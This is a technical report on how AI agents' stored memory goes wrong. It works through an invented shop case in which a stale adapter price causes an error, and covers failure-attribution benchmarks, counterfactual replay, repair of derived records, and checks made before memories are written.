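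The version of each record matters because memory software may edit a record after the assistant has read it. If the log contains only the record's number, an auditor who looks up the record later may find "€49" and wrongly conclude that the assistant misread a correct price.

With these entries, an auditor can sort many failures before running any tests. *MemFail* (2026), a test of memory systems, counts a failure as a reasoning error only if the retrieved records were correct and relevant and the answer contradicted or ignored them. If the records were missing, irrelevant or incomplete, the fault lies in storage or retrieval. The adapter record lacked its end date, which points to storage under this rule. *MemAudit* (2026) adds an earlier check of whether the conversation ever contained the missing information, since a system can't store, for example, a delivery address that the customer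 never gave.

*Know It, Act on It* (2026) separates the stages by experiment. It examines 722 cases in which an agent using the memory system Mem0 could state a user's preference when asked but didn't act on it. The researchers first gave the model the passage of conversation that contained the preference. If that fixed the answer, retrieval had failed. If it didn't, they told the model the preference directly. If the model then succeeded, it had failed to understand the passage. If it still failed, it had not applied what it was told. The shop could do the same by giving its assistant the price tool's original reply, "€39, offer ends 28 February", and then, if the answer is still wrong, telling it that the offer has ended.

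### When the cause lies in an earlier session

The log of 2 March contains a customer's question, a retrieved record and an answer that matches the record. It shows that the agent didn't call the price tool, but not how the end date went missing from the record. The end date was lost on 27 February, in a conversation where the customer received the right price, so nobody had a reason to investigate. If the shop deletes its logs after 30 days but keeps its records for a year, an auditor in April will find the record but not the tool reply it came from. The shop therefore needs to keep its logs at least as long as the records that came from those conversations.

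Complete logs can still be hard to use. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, found that a memory system's trace of a long history can reach tens of megabytes. In a chronological list, the February write appears thousands of entries before the March answer, with nothing to connect them. Their software therefore records a graph. Some points in the graph are pieces of information, such as messages, stored records and prompts. Others are operations that turn one piece into another, such as a search or a call to the model. Arrows show what each operation used and produced.

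For the adapter, an auditor could follow the arrows back from the answer through the retrieval, the record and the write to the price tool's reply. The end date is in the reply but missing from the record, so it was lost during the write. The shop can also use the arrows to help find other records that depend on the faulty one.

### The earliest step that would have changed the result

Most research on failure attribution looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. In simplified notation, the decisive step is

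*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

Here τ is the original run, τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the same run with the mistake at step *t* corrected, and *Z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Many mistakes are not decisive. If an assistant misspells a product name, gets an error message and tries again, correcting the spelling would not change the final answer.

Definitions of the decisive error differ on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues also correct the later steps, and Deng, Zhong and colleagues make a similar assumption. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, instead let the system run again from the corrected step, and it may then make a new mistake. Suppose the shop corrects the February write but the assistant would have ignored the end date anyway. The write is decisive under the first definition, because the assistant's later reading of the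 record is corrected too. It is not decisive under the second, because the assistant still tells the customer €39.

### Finding the step by reading a log

Zhang and colleagues built the first large test of this task, called Who&When. It has 184 logs of failed attempts to answer difficult questions, from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs and marking the decisive step in each. Each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels before they discussed the doubtful cases. The labels are the experts' opinions about what a correction would have done, because they did not run the corrected versions.

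The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same steps in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. Reading the whole log was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading one step at a time was best for naming the exact step, but with only 14.2% accuracy. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in naming the exact step.

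Wrong answers are hard to trace partly because the consequences of a mistake can look worse than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and then spent many steps trying to recover. A reader looking for the most obvious error will pick one of the failed recoveries. The paper's method, SOAP, uses a model's attention patterns to estimate which earlier steps each later step relied on. When a later step looks suspect, SOAP treats the steps it relied on as more likely sources of the error.

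Other methods also try to distinguish the step where an error began from the steps that passed it on. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a model work out how the task should have gone before it sees the agent's intermediate steps, so that the agent's faulty reasoning is less likely to mislead it. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used which information. In one example, an agent retrieves a correct table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooks the film *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and step 19 gives a count of five instead of six. The map connects the three steps, and comparing the table with the second agent's reading of it identifies step 16 as the source of the error. Removing these connections from the final judgement lowered the method's accuracy from 52.7% to 40.2%. ReCast instead trains a small model to recognise decisive steps from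 a larger model's internal activations.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked current models. These are the shares of decisive steps that each approach identified exactly, with short logs averaging about 9 steps and long ones about 29:

| Approach | Short logs | Long logs | All logs |
|---|---|---|---|
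| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% | about 14% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time, without the correct answer | 15.3% | 8.8% | about 13% |
| FALAT, Rafi and colleagues | 46.0% | 29.1% | about 41% |
| ReCast, Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% | 41.6% |
| SOAP, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% | about 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra asked directly, Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 35.7% | about 47% |
| DeFA, Deng, Zheng and colleagues | – | – | 52.7% |

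The approximate totals weight the two groups by their number of logs. The ranking is uncertain because the studies used different models and sometimes different parts of the benchmark. FALAT's two figures, for example, come from different models. Zheng and colleagues' percentages correspond to 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so one long log changes the long-log result by 3.6 percentage points. Still, a strong current model with a simple instruction does about as well as most specialised methods, and every approach gets at least nearly half of the logs wrong. DeFA's accuracy on logs of 33 to 130 steps was 17.2%.

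Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. DeFA reached 80.3% on a sample of its text logs, and ReCast reached 91.4% after training on other logs from the same benchmark. But each failure there comes from a single error that researchers inserted into a run that had been going well, which is probably easier to find than errors that occur naturally. Even the simplest method in the DeFA comparison, reading the whole log at once, scored about 70% on this benchmark.

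Zheng and colleagues also found that models may contain information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers. They trained a simple classifier, a probe, on the internal activations of small models. For Qwen 7B on short logs, the probe found 47.6% of the decisive steps, while the best of three ways of asking the model found 14.3%. However, the probe was trained on logs with the decisive step marked, and the model received no such examples, so some of the gap may come from the probe's training rather than from information missing from the model's answers.

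### Tests that include lasting memory

These scores don't measure how well a method would trace the adapter error, because each log in Who&When covers one attempt at one question. If the agent read a bad record from an earlier session, the log would show the read but not the step that created the record.

MemTrace covers the history of stored records. Deng, Zhong and colleagues collected 160 failures from four systems that answer questions about long conversation histories. One system puts the whole history in the context, one searches the original messages, and the other two, Mem0 and EverMemOS, rewrite the history into records. Annotators identified the earliest decisive operation in each failure. A model then tried to find the same operation, given the correct answer to the question.

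The best method, using GPT-5.4, identified 46.25% of the faulty operations, compared with 18.75% when the model read the whole trace at once. The method was 87.5% accurate for the system that searched original messages, 55% for Mem0 and 35% for EverMemOS, so errors were easier to trace when the system had not rewritten the messages. It was only 7.5% accurate for the system that put everything in the context, perhaps because that system's trace has few separate operations to follow.

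The best method searched a list of operations, including what each had received and produced, instead of following the graph's arrows. The method that followed the arrows scored 38.1% and used about six times as much text. For a team with a limited budget, complete inputs and outputs for each operation may be more useful than an elaborate graph. But the benchmark tests answers to questions, not agents that also call tools, and each case has a single decisive fault. Deng, Zhong and colleagues also didn't replay the corrected histories, because this would have been too expensive.

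### Replaying the adapter case

A log can show that the assistant read "€39" and then said "€39", but the assistant might have given that price anyway, for instance by guessing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure should test the claim by restoring the situation just before the failure, changing only the suspected item and letting the agent continue. Such tests are still rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model counted a single paper that restored a saved state and continued the same agent from it, and the other model counted three.

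To replay the adapter case, the shop restores the memory store as it was on 2 March and uses the same model, instructions, question and date. The price tool has to return €49, the price on that day, even if the price has changed since. The replay must also not send real emails or write to the real memory store. The shop runs it once without any change, to check that the error appears, and then tries three corrections. These are the invented results:

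| What the shop changes | What happens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The assistant reads the record and skips the price tool | €39 |
| Removes the €39 record | The assistant finds no price and calls the tool | €49 |
| Repeats the February write, this time keeping the end date | The assistant sees that the offer has ended and calls the tool | €49 |
| Keeps the record but forces a price lookup | The assistant reads both prices and uses the current one | €49 |

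Removing the record shows that the wrong answer depended on it, but not what was wrong with it. Repeating the February write is the only way to test whether the missing end date mattered. The forced lookup might also fail with some models, because it leaves the old price in the context and models sometimes repeat it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe further changes that help rule out other explanations. The shop can replace the €39 record with an irrelevant one of the same length, such as the adapter's colour, to check whether the amount of text affects the answer. It can also keep the text and change its stated source. In an experiment they cite, the rate at which models corrected an identical wrong claim differed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on whether the claim appeared as their own reasoning or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. A replay that loses the source labels may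 therefore produce a different answer for reasons unrelated to the price.

Correcting either the write in February or the lookup in March gives the customer the right price. By the usual definition, the write is the cause because it came first, but that's a convention for choosing among several corrections. The shop could also look further back. The write might have been correct if the price tool had returned the end date in a separate field, or if the assistant's instructions had required dates in every record.

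Which correction to focus on depends partly on who is asking. The team that runs the memory software can change how it writes records. A team that runs only the email assistant may have no control over the shared store, but it can make its assistant check prices. Smith could have prevented the egg delivery by reading the cart before paying, whatever had gone wrong inside the agent. It is therefore more useful to report which change the shop tested and what happened than to name a single cause.

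### Two records that each cause the error

Now suppose that the email assistant also checked the price on 28 February and saved its own record, "adapter €39". The memory store contains two wrong records by March, and either one is enough to make the assistant skip the price tool:

| Records left in the store | Answer on 2 March |
|---|---|
| Both | €39 |
| Only the chat assistant's record | €39 |
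| Only the email assistant's record | €39 |
| Neither | €49 |

The two records together fully explain the error, but removing either one alone doesn't change the answer. An auditor who removes one record at a time may therefore conclude that memory had nothing to do with the error. Correcting only the first February write also has no effect, because the second record is still there.

The search software can hide a cause in the same way. If the store holds fifty quotations of €39 and the search returns eight, the search will return another eight if those are deleted. The auditor needs to remove every record that makes the same claim, then check whether the answer changes.

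Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since there are 255 ways to remove one or more of eight records. A faster method is to remove all eight and then restore each one alone, which takes nine tests. In the adapter case, this would show that each record produces the error on its own. The method misses errors that need two records together, such as "the adapter costs the same as the charger" and "the charger costs €39". Removing either of those corrects the answer, so an auditor should also run the original test of removing one record at a time, which will find these errors.

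Researchers disagree about what to call the cause in such cases. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the cause is the first write, because they assume that everything after the correction goes right, including the second write. Rafi and colleagues define the cause as the smallest set of steps whose correction is enough to fix the answer. Here that set has one step, the decision in March not to check the price. It would contain both writes only if the auditor looked at the writes alone. Rafi and colleagues test their method only on cases with one marked step, and acknowledge that it may not work when errors interact.

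When no single correction repairs the failure, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction reduces it most. If the auditor again considers only the writes, correcting either one alone doesn't reduce the failure, so the rule can't choose between them. The paper's scoring procedure corrects every step up to a given point and leaves the rest unchanged, so the answer would first change at the second write. An auditor could therefore trace the same wrong price to the first write, the second write, both writes or the missing price check, depending on the method and the steps considered.

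### When replays give different answers

A replay that produces the right answer doesn't prove that the change was responsible, because the agent might have answered correctly on another attempt without the change. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), the output of a model on a provider's servers can vary even at temperature 0, because the way the provider groups requests can cause small rounding differences. A model that runs alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed can repeat its output exactly.

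Suppose the shop replays the adapter question 20 times without any change, and the assistant answers €39 in 14 runs and checks the price in the other six. A single replay without the record that gives €49 would mean little, since 30% of the unchanged runs did the same. *ReplayRCA* (2026) handles this by comparing each correction with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and then continues afresh:

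effect = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action

If 19 of 20 replays without the record give €49, removing the record raises the rate from 30% to 95%, an effect of 65 percentage points. With so few runs, the true effect could plausibly be from about 43 to 87 points, but the record clearly matters. Smaller effects take far more runs to detect. The shop would need about 290 runs with a correction and another 290 without it to detect reliably that the correction reduces errors from 30% to 20%.

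Running a faulty replay more times won't correct it. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes that averaging reduces random variation but can't normally remove a systematic error. If the price tool in the replay returns today's price instead of the one from 2 March, every run will contain the same mistake.

Such faults can be hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20%. The saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched the original run.

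The final result was the same in every run, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem. The shop should compare each step of an unchanged replay with the original log, because two replays can match and both be wrong.

Exact replay is not always possible. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 70 of 94 recorded coding runs replayed exactly. The other 24 had printed values that differ each time, such as random tokens. The researchers excluded these runs because continuing from a different state would have tested a different history.

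Rare errors are the hardest to reproduce. If an assistant makes no mistake in 20 unchanged replays, its true error rate in that situation could still be as high as 14%. If the same shopping list led Smith's agent to order 72 eggs once in 500 attempts, 20 replays would have a 96% chance of not reproducing the error. The log of the original run would then be the only useful evidence.

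## Correcting memory and the conclusions drawn from it

Once the shop has traced the wrong price to the February record, the obvious repair is to change €39 to €49. But the assistants have also used the old price to work out which orders reach €120 and so qualify for free delivery. They saved these conclusions as separate records, which contain only the words in the first column:

| Stored conclusion | Total at €39 | Total at €49 | Still true? |
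|---|---|---|---|
| Two adapters miss free delivery | €78 | €98 | Yes |
| Three adapters miss free delivery | €117 | €147 | No |
| Four adapters qualify for free delivery | €156 | €196 | Yes |

A search of the memory store for "€39" finds none of these records. An assistant that reads the record about three adapters may still charge for delivery or advise the customer to buy a fourth adapter to avoid the charge.

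### Which records need repair

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sets of records. Suppose a correction changes the known facts from *X* to *X*′. For a derived record *v*, let *y*ᵥ be the stored answer and *F*ᵥ(*X*) the right answer given the facts *X*.

- **Dependants** are all the records that the agent worked out from the corrected fact, directly or through other records.
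- **Dependants whose right answer changes** are those where *F*ᵥ(*X*) ≠ *F*ᵥ(*X*′).
- **Dependants whose stored answer is now wrong** are those where *y*ᵥ ≠ *F*ᵥ(*X*′).

All three delivery records depend on the price, but the correct answer changes only for the record about three adapters, so only that record is now wrong.

Whether the correct answer has changed doesn't determine whether the stored record is wrong, because the agent may have miscalculated in the first place. A record that two adapters qualify for free delivery would be wrong at both the old and new prices. A record that three qualify would have been wrong at the old price but would happen to be right at the new one.

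Only the wrong records need repair, but the shop can't be sure which those are without working out every answer again. In practice, it has to decide which dependent records to recheck.

### A test with delayed corrections

Chae and colleagues ran 50 simulated episodes in which a supply-chain assistant received 24 facts, one at a time, about invented companies, ports and factories. Six of the facts were wrong, and the researchers corrected each one 20 steps after it arrived. In the meantime, the assistant answered yes-or-no questions using rules such as "at least two of these four facts hold". It stored its answers and used them to answer later questions, in chains of up to five levels. The researchers ran the assistant on two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek Flash.

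After the corrections, they asked 462 questions. Accuracy was 0.907 when the fact had been corrected but the outdated conclusion was still in memory. Removing the conclusion raised accuracy to 0.996. Replacing it with an unrelated conclusion of the same length gave 0.991, so the harm came from the content of the old conclusion rather than the extra text.

Old conclusions did more harm in a public test whose questions require several lookups, each depending on the previous answer. When an update had made a stored intermediate answer wrong, Luna's accuracy was 55.3% and DeepSeek's was 76.3%. Without stored intermediate answers, their accuracy was 92.1% and 97.4%, and removing the outdated answers restored it to those levels.

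Software can find the conclusions that need rechecking by following recorded links from a fact to whatever the agent derived from it. Chae and colleagues had a model choose the links by picking out the facts that materially supported each new conclusion. In the longest chains, these links led to only about half of the conclusions that depended on the fact, but at every chain length they led to 95–100% of the wrong conclusions. The same number of random links, with the same share of genuine ones, led to only about two-thirds of the wrong conclusions.

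### Why half the links can be enough

The model's links worked because they nearly always contained a certificate, a set of facts that settles a conclusion regardless of the other facts.

Suppose the shop gives free delivery if an order reaches €120 or the customer is a member. A member orders four adapters, and the assistant stores "free delivery". Membership and an order total of at least €120 are each a certificate for that conclusion, because either is enough for free delivery. If the software links the conclusion only to the membership, it can safely ignore a change in the adapter's price. If the membership lapses, the software uses the link to find the conclusion, and the assistant works it out again from all the current facts, including the order total.

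In this example, changing either fact alone would not have changed the conclusion. Software that links a conclusion only to facts that would have changed it on their own would therefore record no links. If the membership lapsed and the customer then cut the order to two adapters, the assistant would still promise free delivery.

Chae and colleagues compared these approaches in runs where the assistant made the repairs as the episode went on. The ranges cover the two models:

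| What the software did after a correction | Wrong conclusions reached | Recalculations per episode | Wrong final answers per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left all conclusions alone | – | 0 | 0.47–0.53 |
| Removed all dependants without recalculating | – | 0 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Followed random links | 64–66% | 6.6–6.7 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Followed links to facts that mattered on their own | 83% | 2.7–2.8 | 0.12–0.14 |
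| Followed links chosen by a model | 97–100% | 6.0 | 0–0.05 |
| Followed one smallest certificate | 98–100% | 4.6–4.7 | 0–0.04 |
| Followed all links | 100% | 10.8 | 0–0.02 |

Removing every dependant without recalculating was worse than doing nothing, probably because it also removed correct conclusions that later questions needed.

Chae and colleagues prove that, after each repair, every stored conclusion will match the current facts if four conditions hold:

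- The rules and the pattern of dependencies stay fixed.
- The agent calculates each conclusion correctly from its stored inputs.
- The recorded links contain a certificate for each conclusion.
- After a correction, the software withdraws every conclusion the links lead to. It recalculates them in order from all their current inputs, including those without a link, and records new links.

The guarantee covers agreement with the current facts, so a conclusion can still be wrong if another fact is wrong. In the experiment, the model's links lacked a certificate for only five of more than 4,100 correctly calculated conclusions, and none of the five led to a missed error. All 16 errors that the repairs missed came from Luna's own miscalculations. Poor retrieval did more damage. When the search randomly omitted a quarter of the facts a rule needed, there were still about 1.5 to 1.8 wrong answers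 per episode, even with complete links.

Having a model choose the links saved less than it appears from the table, because DeepSeek used about 100,000 tokens per episode to choose them, at least 40 times as many as the repairs saved. Ordinary software with the rule built in can record links with almost no computation.

Certificates also don't reduce the work if a conclusion needs all its inputs. A total always depends on both price and quantity, so each delivery record in the shop needs a link to the price. The shop could avoid unnecessary work by storing the price range in which each conclusion holds. An order of two adapters misses free delivery while the price is below €60, an order of three misses it below €40, and an order of four qualifies at €30 or more. The rise from €39 to €49 crosses only the €40 limit, so only the record for the three-adapter order would need rechecking.

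### Missing links

Programs recorded the reasons for their conclusions long before language models existed. In 1979, Doyle developed a truth maintenance system (TMS) that recorded what each piece of information was computed from and used these records to trace the consequences of a change. *An Assumption-Based TMS* (De Kleer, 1986) describes a system that tracks the sets of assumptions under which each conclusion holds, so that a program can work with several scenarios at once. The shop could use this approach to keep conclusions for the February and March prices side by side, which would help with refunds.

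In truth maintenance systems, one part of the program drew the inferences and another recorded them. An agent's reasons are often scattered through ordinary conversation, so the links between those reasons and its conclusions are harder to capture. *PACMI* (2026) applies truth maintenance to agent memory, but annotators supplied the links for its tests.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when links are missing. Its method withdraws every dependant of a record that someone has deleted, corrected or made obsolete. It then rebuilds the dependants worth the effort, tests them and returns those that pass. With complete links, no affected record stayed in use, because the method is designed to withdraw everything the links lead to. In six existing memory systems, 70–94% of affected records did. When the researchers removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of affected records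 stayed in use.

One missing link can hide every record beyond it. If the software can reach a record only through a chain of *n* links, and each link is missing with probability *p*, the chance of missing the record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 19 links, this gives 17%, 32% and 62% when 1%, 2% and 5% of links are missing. The measured shares were 17.7%, 34.2% and 61.8%, roughly what we would expect if each affected record were at the end of a 19-link chain.

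These figures count every dependant still in use as a failure, even if it is still correct. By the same measure, the model-chosen links in Chae and colleagues' test would have failed on 44–45% of dependants, although they reached nearly all the wrong ones. But the model chose those links for their relevance, whereas random losses can remove the ones that matter. False links are less dangerous than missing ones. In the same test, adding many false links raised the number of recalculations from 10 to 18 per episode, but every wrong conclusion was reached. If the shop is unsure whether a conclusion depends on a price, it should record the link.

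*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why links are easiest to record when the agent reaches a conclusion. In one simulated history, a software library passes a safety check that depends on a valid signing key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key, but doesn't name the library. An agent with an ordinary memory published 62% of the items that had become unsafe because of something they depended on.

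Tether, a system for agents, stores the links with each check result. If a link leads to a failure, Tether shows the agent the old result as unsettled, and the agent can check again. This cut unsafe publications to 0.3%, but the rate rose to 9–22% when the user described the dependencies in a different session from the check. In that test, the agent wrongly published 40 of the 81 affected items with a missing link and 1 of the 370 with complete links.

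Treating every earlier result as unsettled after any failure was as safe as Tether in the main test and needed no links, but it took 32% more checks. A small shop with incomplete links might reasonably accept the extra checks.

### Comparing the ways to repair

The shop has four main ways to repair its memory:

| Method | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw and repair every dependant | Recalculating records that were still right | Missing records that have no link |
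| Roll back and rerun the affected steps | Detailed logs and new model calls | The error returns later |
| Delete records | Losing useful information | Leaving old conclusions behind |
| Rebuild the store from source logs | Processing the history again | Making new errors when writing records |

Zhao and colleagues' method skips records that take a lot of resources to rebuild. It restored 91–94% as many records as an attempt to repair everything, using 57–76% of the resources. Even the attempt to repair everything restored only 5.5–48.8% of the records the researchers considered candidates for rebuilding, so a shop that withdraws records will probably lose some permanently.

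Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, compared rollback with deletion in 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support cases. The researchers identified the faulty records for each method in advance. Their rollback deletes those records, traces the steps that used them and reruns only the steps needed for a new answer. The fourth column below multiplies the share of corrected answers by the share of those that were still correct when the researchers asked again:

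| Method | Answer corrected | Error returned | Still correct when asked again | Good records kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete all retrieved records | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Roll back and rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
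| Roll back and rerun most steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Selective rollback corrected the most answers at first, but letting a model decide gave more lasting corrections. Selective rollback did particularly poorly on stale records (the type of error in the shop), as the error returned in 78.1% of the corrected cases. Rerunning most steps was the most dependable method, but it needed about four times as many model calls as selective rollback.

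The test involved little repair of derived records. The method classed 141 of the 143 it considered as independently supported and withdrew none. Its rule keeps a conclusion if at least one of its sources is unaffected, even if that source supports only part of the conclusion. In the shop, this could preserve "three adapters miss free delivery" because the €120 limit has not changed. When Chae and colleagues adapted the rule to their own test, it triggered no recalculations and left as many wrong answers as making no repairs at all.

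A simpler kind of rollback restores the whole memory store to an earlier version. *ChronoMem* (2026) does this with saved snapshots and an append-only log of every write. If the shop restored the version from before the February write, it would remove the old price and every conclusion drawn from it, even without links between them. But it would also remove every address, preference and order saved since then.

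Rebuilding can recover information that the memory store has lost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping an unaltered log of the original events, from which software can recreate the derived records. In the shop, this could restore the offer's missing end date. But such logs may contain passwords, personal information and false conclusions, so they need protection and a deletion policy. If a customer asks the shop to delete personal data, deleting only the log leaves the summaries made from it in place.

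### Getting the new answer right

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, separate noticing a change from calculating the new answer. They express the share of correct answers after a change as

(1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*

Here *m* is the share of changes the memory misses, *r* is the accuracy of recalculated answers, and *a* is the accuracy of answers when the memory has missed a change.

One derived record listed a person's important contacts, based on the number of recent meetings with each. The researchers changed the definitions of this and similar records. A memory system that detected none of the changes gave the right answer 7.5% of the time. Another detected nearly every change and had the model Qwen3.5-9B recalculate the answers, but only 6.7% were right. Ordinary code that applied the new definitions got all of them right.

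Across several kinds of change, four open-weight models recalculated at most 25% of such answers correctly, compared with at least 91% for code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 91.8% when it could read every relevant record, but used up to 44,357 tokens per answer. When Qwen wrote a program instead of answering directly, it closed more than half of the gap to exact code. However, these programs sometimes returned values from deleted records.

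For the shop, the code is one multiplication and a comparison with €120. Running it takes so little compute that the shop has little reason to store the delivery conclusions.

Links can also miss records that did not exist when the agent reached its conclusion. If the assistant stores "this customer has spent €90 this month" with links to three orders, a fourth order makes the total wrong without changing any of the linked records. The shop can avoid this by linking the total to the customer's whole order list. In Xu and colleagues' test, links based on the model's own citations missed 16.9% of the changed answers after edits to records and 32.4% after changes to definitions, mostly because new records had begun to count. *MemDerive* (2026) also found that current memory systems rarely carry unstated changes through to the conclusions they affect.

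### The order of work

The shop can now repair the adapter's price in this order:

1. **Correct the source.** Store €49 with its source and date, and mark every record of €39, including saved quotations, as a past price.
2. **Stop using the dependants.** Withdraw the delivery conclusions before recalculating any of them. In Zhao and colleagues' test, skipping this step cut the repair time by about half but left every outdated record in use until the repair was complete. If links are missing, withdraw every conclusion about adapter orders.
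3. **Recalculate.** Start with the order totals, then work out delivery charges, and finally rewrite any text that mentions them. Use code for the sums.
4. **Test the result.** In new sessions, ask all three assistants for two, three and four adapters. The answers should be €98 plus delivery, €147 with free delivery and €196 with free delivery. Ask again after the assistants have saved new records, in case the error returns.
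5. **Correct the copies.** Check draft emails, reports and memory exported to other software. Xu and colleagues found that a memory exported without the data it used to detect changes noticed none of the later ones.
6. **Notify customers.** Use the log to find everyone who received the €39 price after the offer ended. A customer with a quotation for three adapters needs the corrected total and delivery charge, and needs to know whether the shop will honour the old quotation. Anyone about to pay should hear from the shop before the rest of the repair begins.

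## Choosing safeguards against stored errors

Preventing a stored error is usually less work than repairing one, but every safeguard takes time, requires money or loses useful information, and some do harm in the wrong conditions. The shop has to decide what its assistants may store, who may write to the store, what each record must include, which records the software retrieves, and what an assistant must check before it answers or acts.

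### Three ways to handle a price

The shop can store a price, store only where to look it up, or have ordinary code insert it. With the third option, the model writes a placeholder such as "[price of adapter]", and the code replaces it with the current price from the price list before the customer sees the answer.

| Method | Advantage | Cost | How it fails | Answer on 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
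| Store "€39" | Fast, and works when the price tool is down | Keeping the record up to date | The price changes | €39 |
| Store "adapter: ask the price tool" | Each lookup returns the current price | A tool call for every answer | The assistant skips the call, asks for the wrong product or misreads the reply | €49, if it makes the call |
| Let code insert the price | The model can't misquote the figure | Programming, and less freedom in wording | The model names the wrong product, or the words around the figure are wrong | €49 |

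Code is the best choice for an exact price, but it has to cover everything that depends on the price. Otherwise the software could put the correct total of €147 into a sentence that still says the order falls short of free delivery. The model might also type a figure instead of using the placeholder, so the software should block any draft containing a price it didn't insert. None of the three methods helps if the price list is wrong.

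A stored price is still useful for refunds. The agent can also fall back on it when the price tool is down, as long as the price hasn't expired and the answer includes when it was checked.

### Checking a record before storing it

The assistants have more reason to store customers' preferences, delivery instructions and compatible laptops, because they can't look these up in a price list. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested a check that runs before each write to memory. A model reads the proposed record and its source and rates from 0 to 1 how well the source supports the record. It does this five times, and the software stores the record only if the average rating is at least 0.7.

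They tested the check on equal numbers of correct and false facts, most of the false ones made by changing a detail. These are the results with the model Qwen2.5-32B:

| Source of the facts | False share of stored facts | Correct facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| Short artificial texts | 1.2% | 100% |
| Conversations about personal details | 36.7% | 93% |
| Long conversations over many sessions | 34.1% | 58% |

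The results on real conversations look worse when errors are less common. The figures for long conversations imply that the check let through about 30% of the false facts and 58% of the correct ones. If only five of 100 proposed facts were false, it would block three or four of them, along with about 40 correct ones. The test was also easier than normal use, because Zhang and Li had already placed the correct facts in memory, which made the false versions easier to detect.

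The check took about 260–365 milliseconds per fact. Asking the model ten times instead of once improved the results by only a point or two, probably because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. A version that reads the model's probability of answering "yes" took 23–28 milliseconds but did worse on the long conversations.

This check would have accepted "the adapter costs €39", because the price tool's reply supports it. Zhang and Li warn that consistency with a source is only a stand-in for correctness. The shop's check also has to test whether the record keeps the end date and other conditions.

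Some agents store whole attempts at a task as examples for later, rather than single facts. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared ways of choosing these examples for three agents, which queried health records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks. Most tests used the small model GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly:

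| Attempts added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. The more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. This helps when the stored output was right and spreads the error when it was wrong. Selective adding can therefore make an agent much better than one with a fixed memory, but for the last row Xiong and colleagues used an evaluator that had the right answers, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer.

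For driving, approval by a model was worse than adding nothing to memory, but for health records it nearly doubled accuracy, even though the "approval" was only the agent's own signal that it had finished. This suggests that even a crude signal can be better than storing everything, but a signal that a task is finished is not evidence that a price is right. *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, guidance from the cloud company AWS, advises against relying on a model to report its own uncertainty and recommends using a second model as judge.

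### When agreement is evidence

Another possible rule is to store an answer only if it agrees with most of the records the agent has just retrieved. Chen and colleagues tested this rule with five models, using agents that answered questions about invented companies from a store of their own earlier answers. The rule helped or made no difference with every model when one in ten of the initial records was false, but it never helped when nine in ten were false.

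Chen and colleagues repeated the second test with seven new facts and three of the models. On average, the stores ended 73%, 75% and 93% false without the rule, and all above 99% false with it. A lone true record can never form a majority, so the rule rejected correct answers that would otherwise have repaired the store. They caution that systems which weigh other signals as well as this very simple rule may behave differently.

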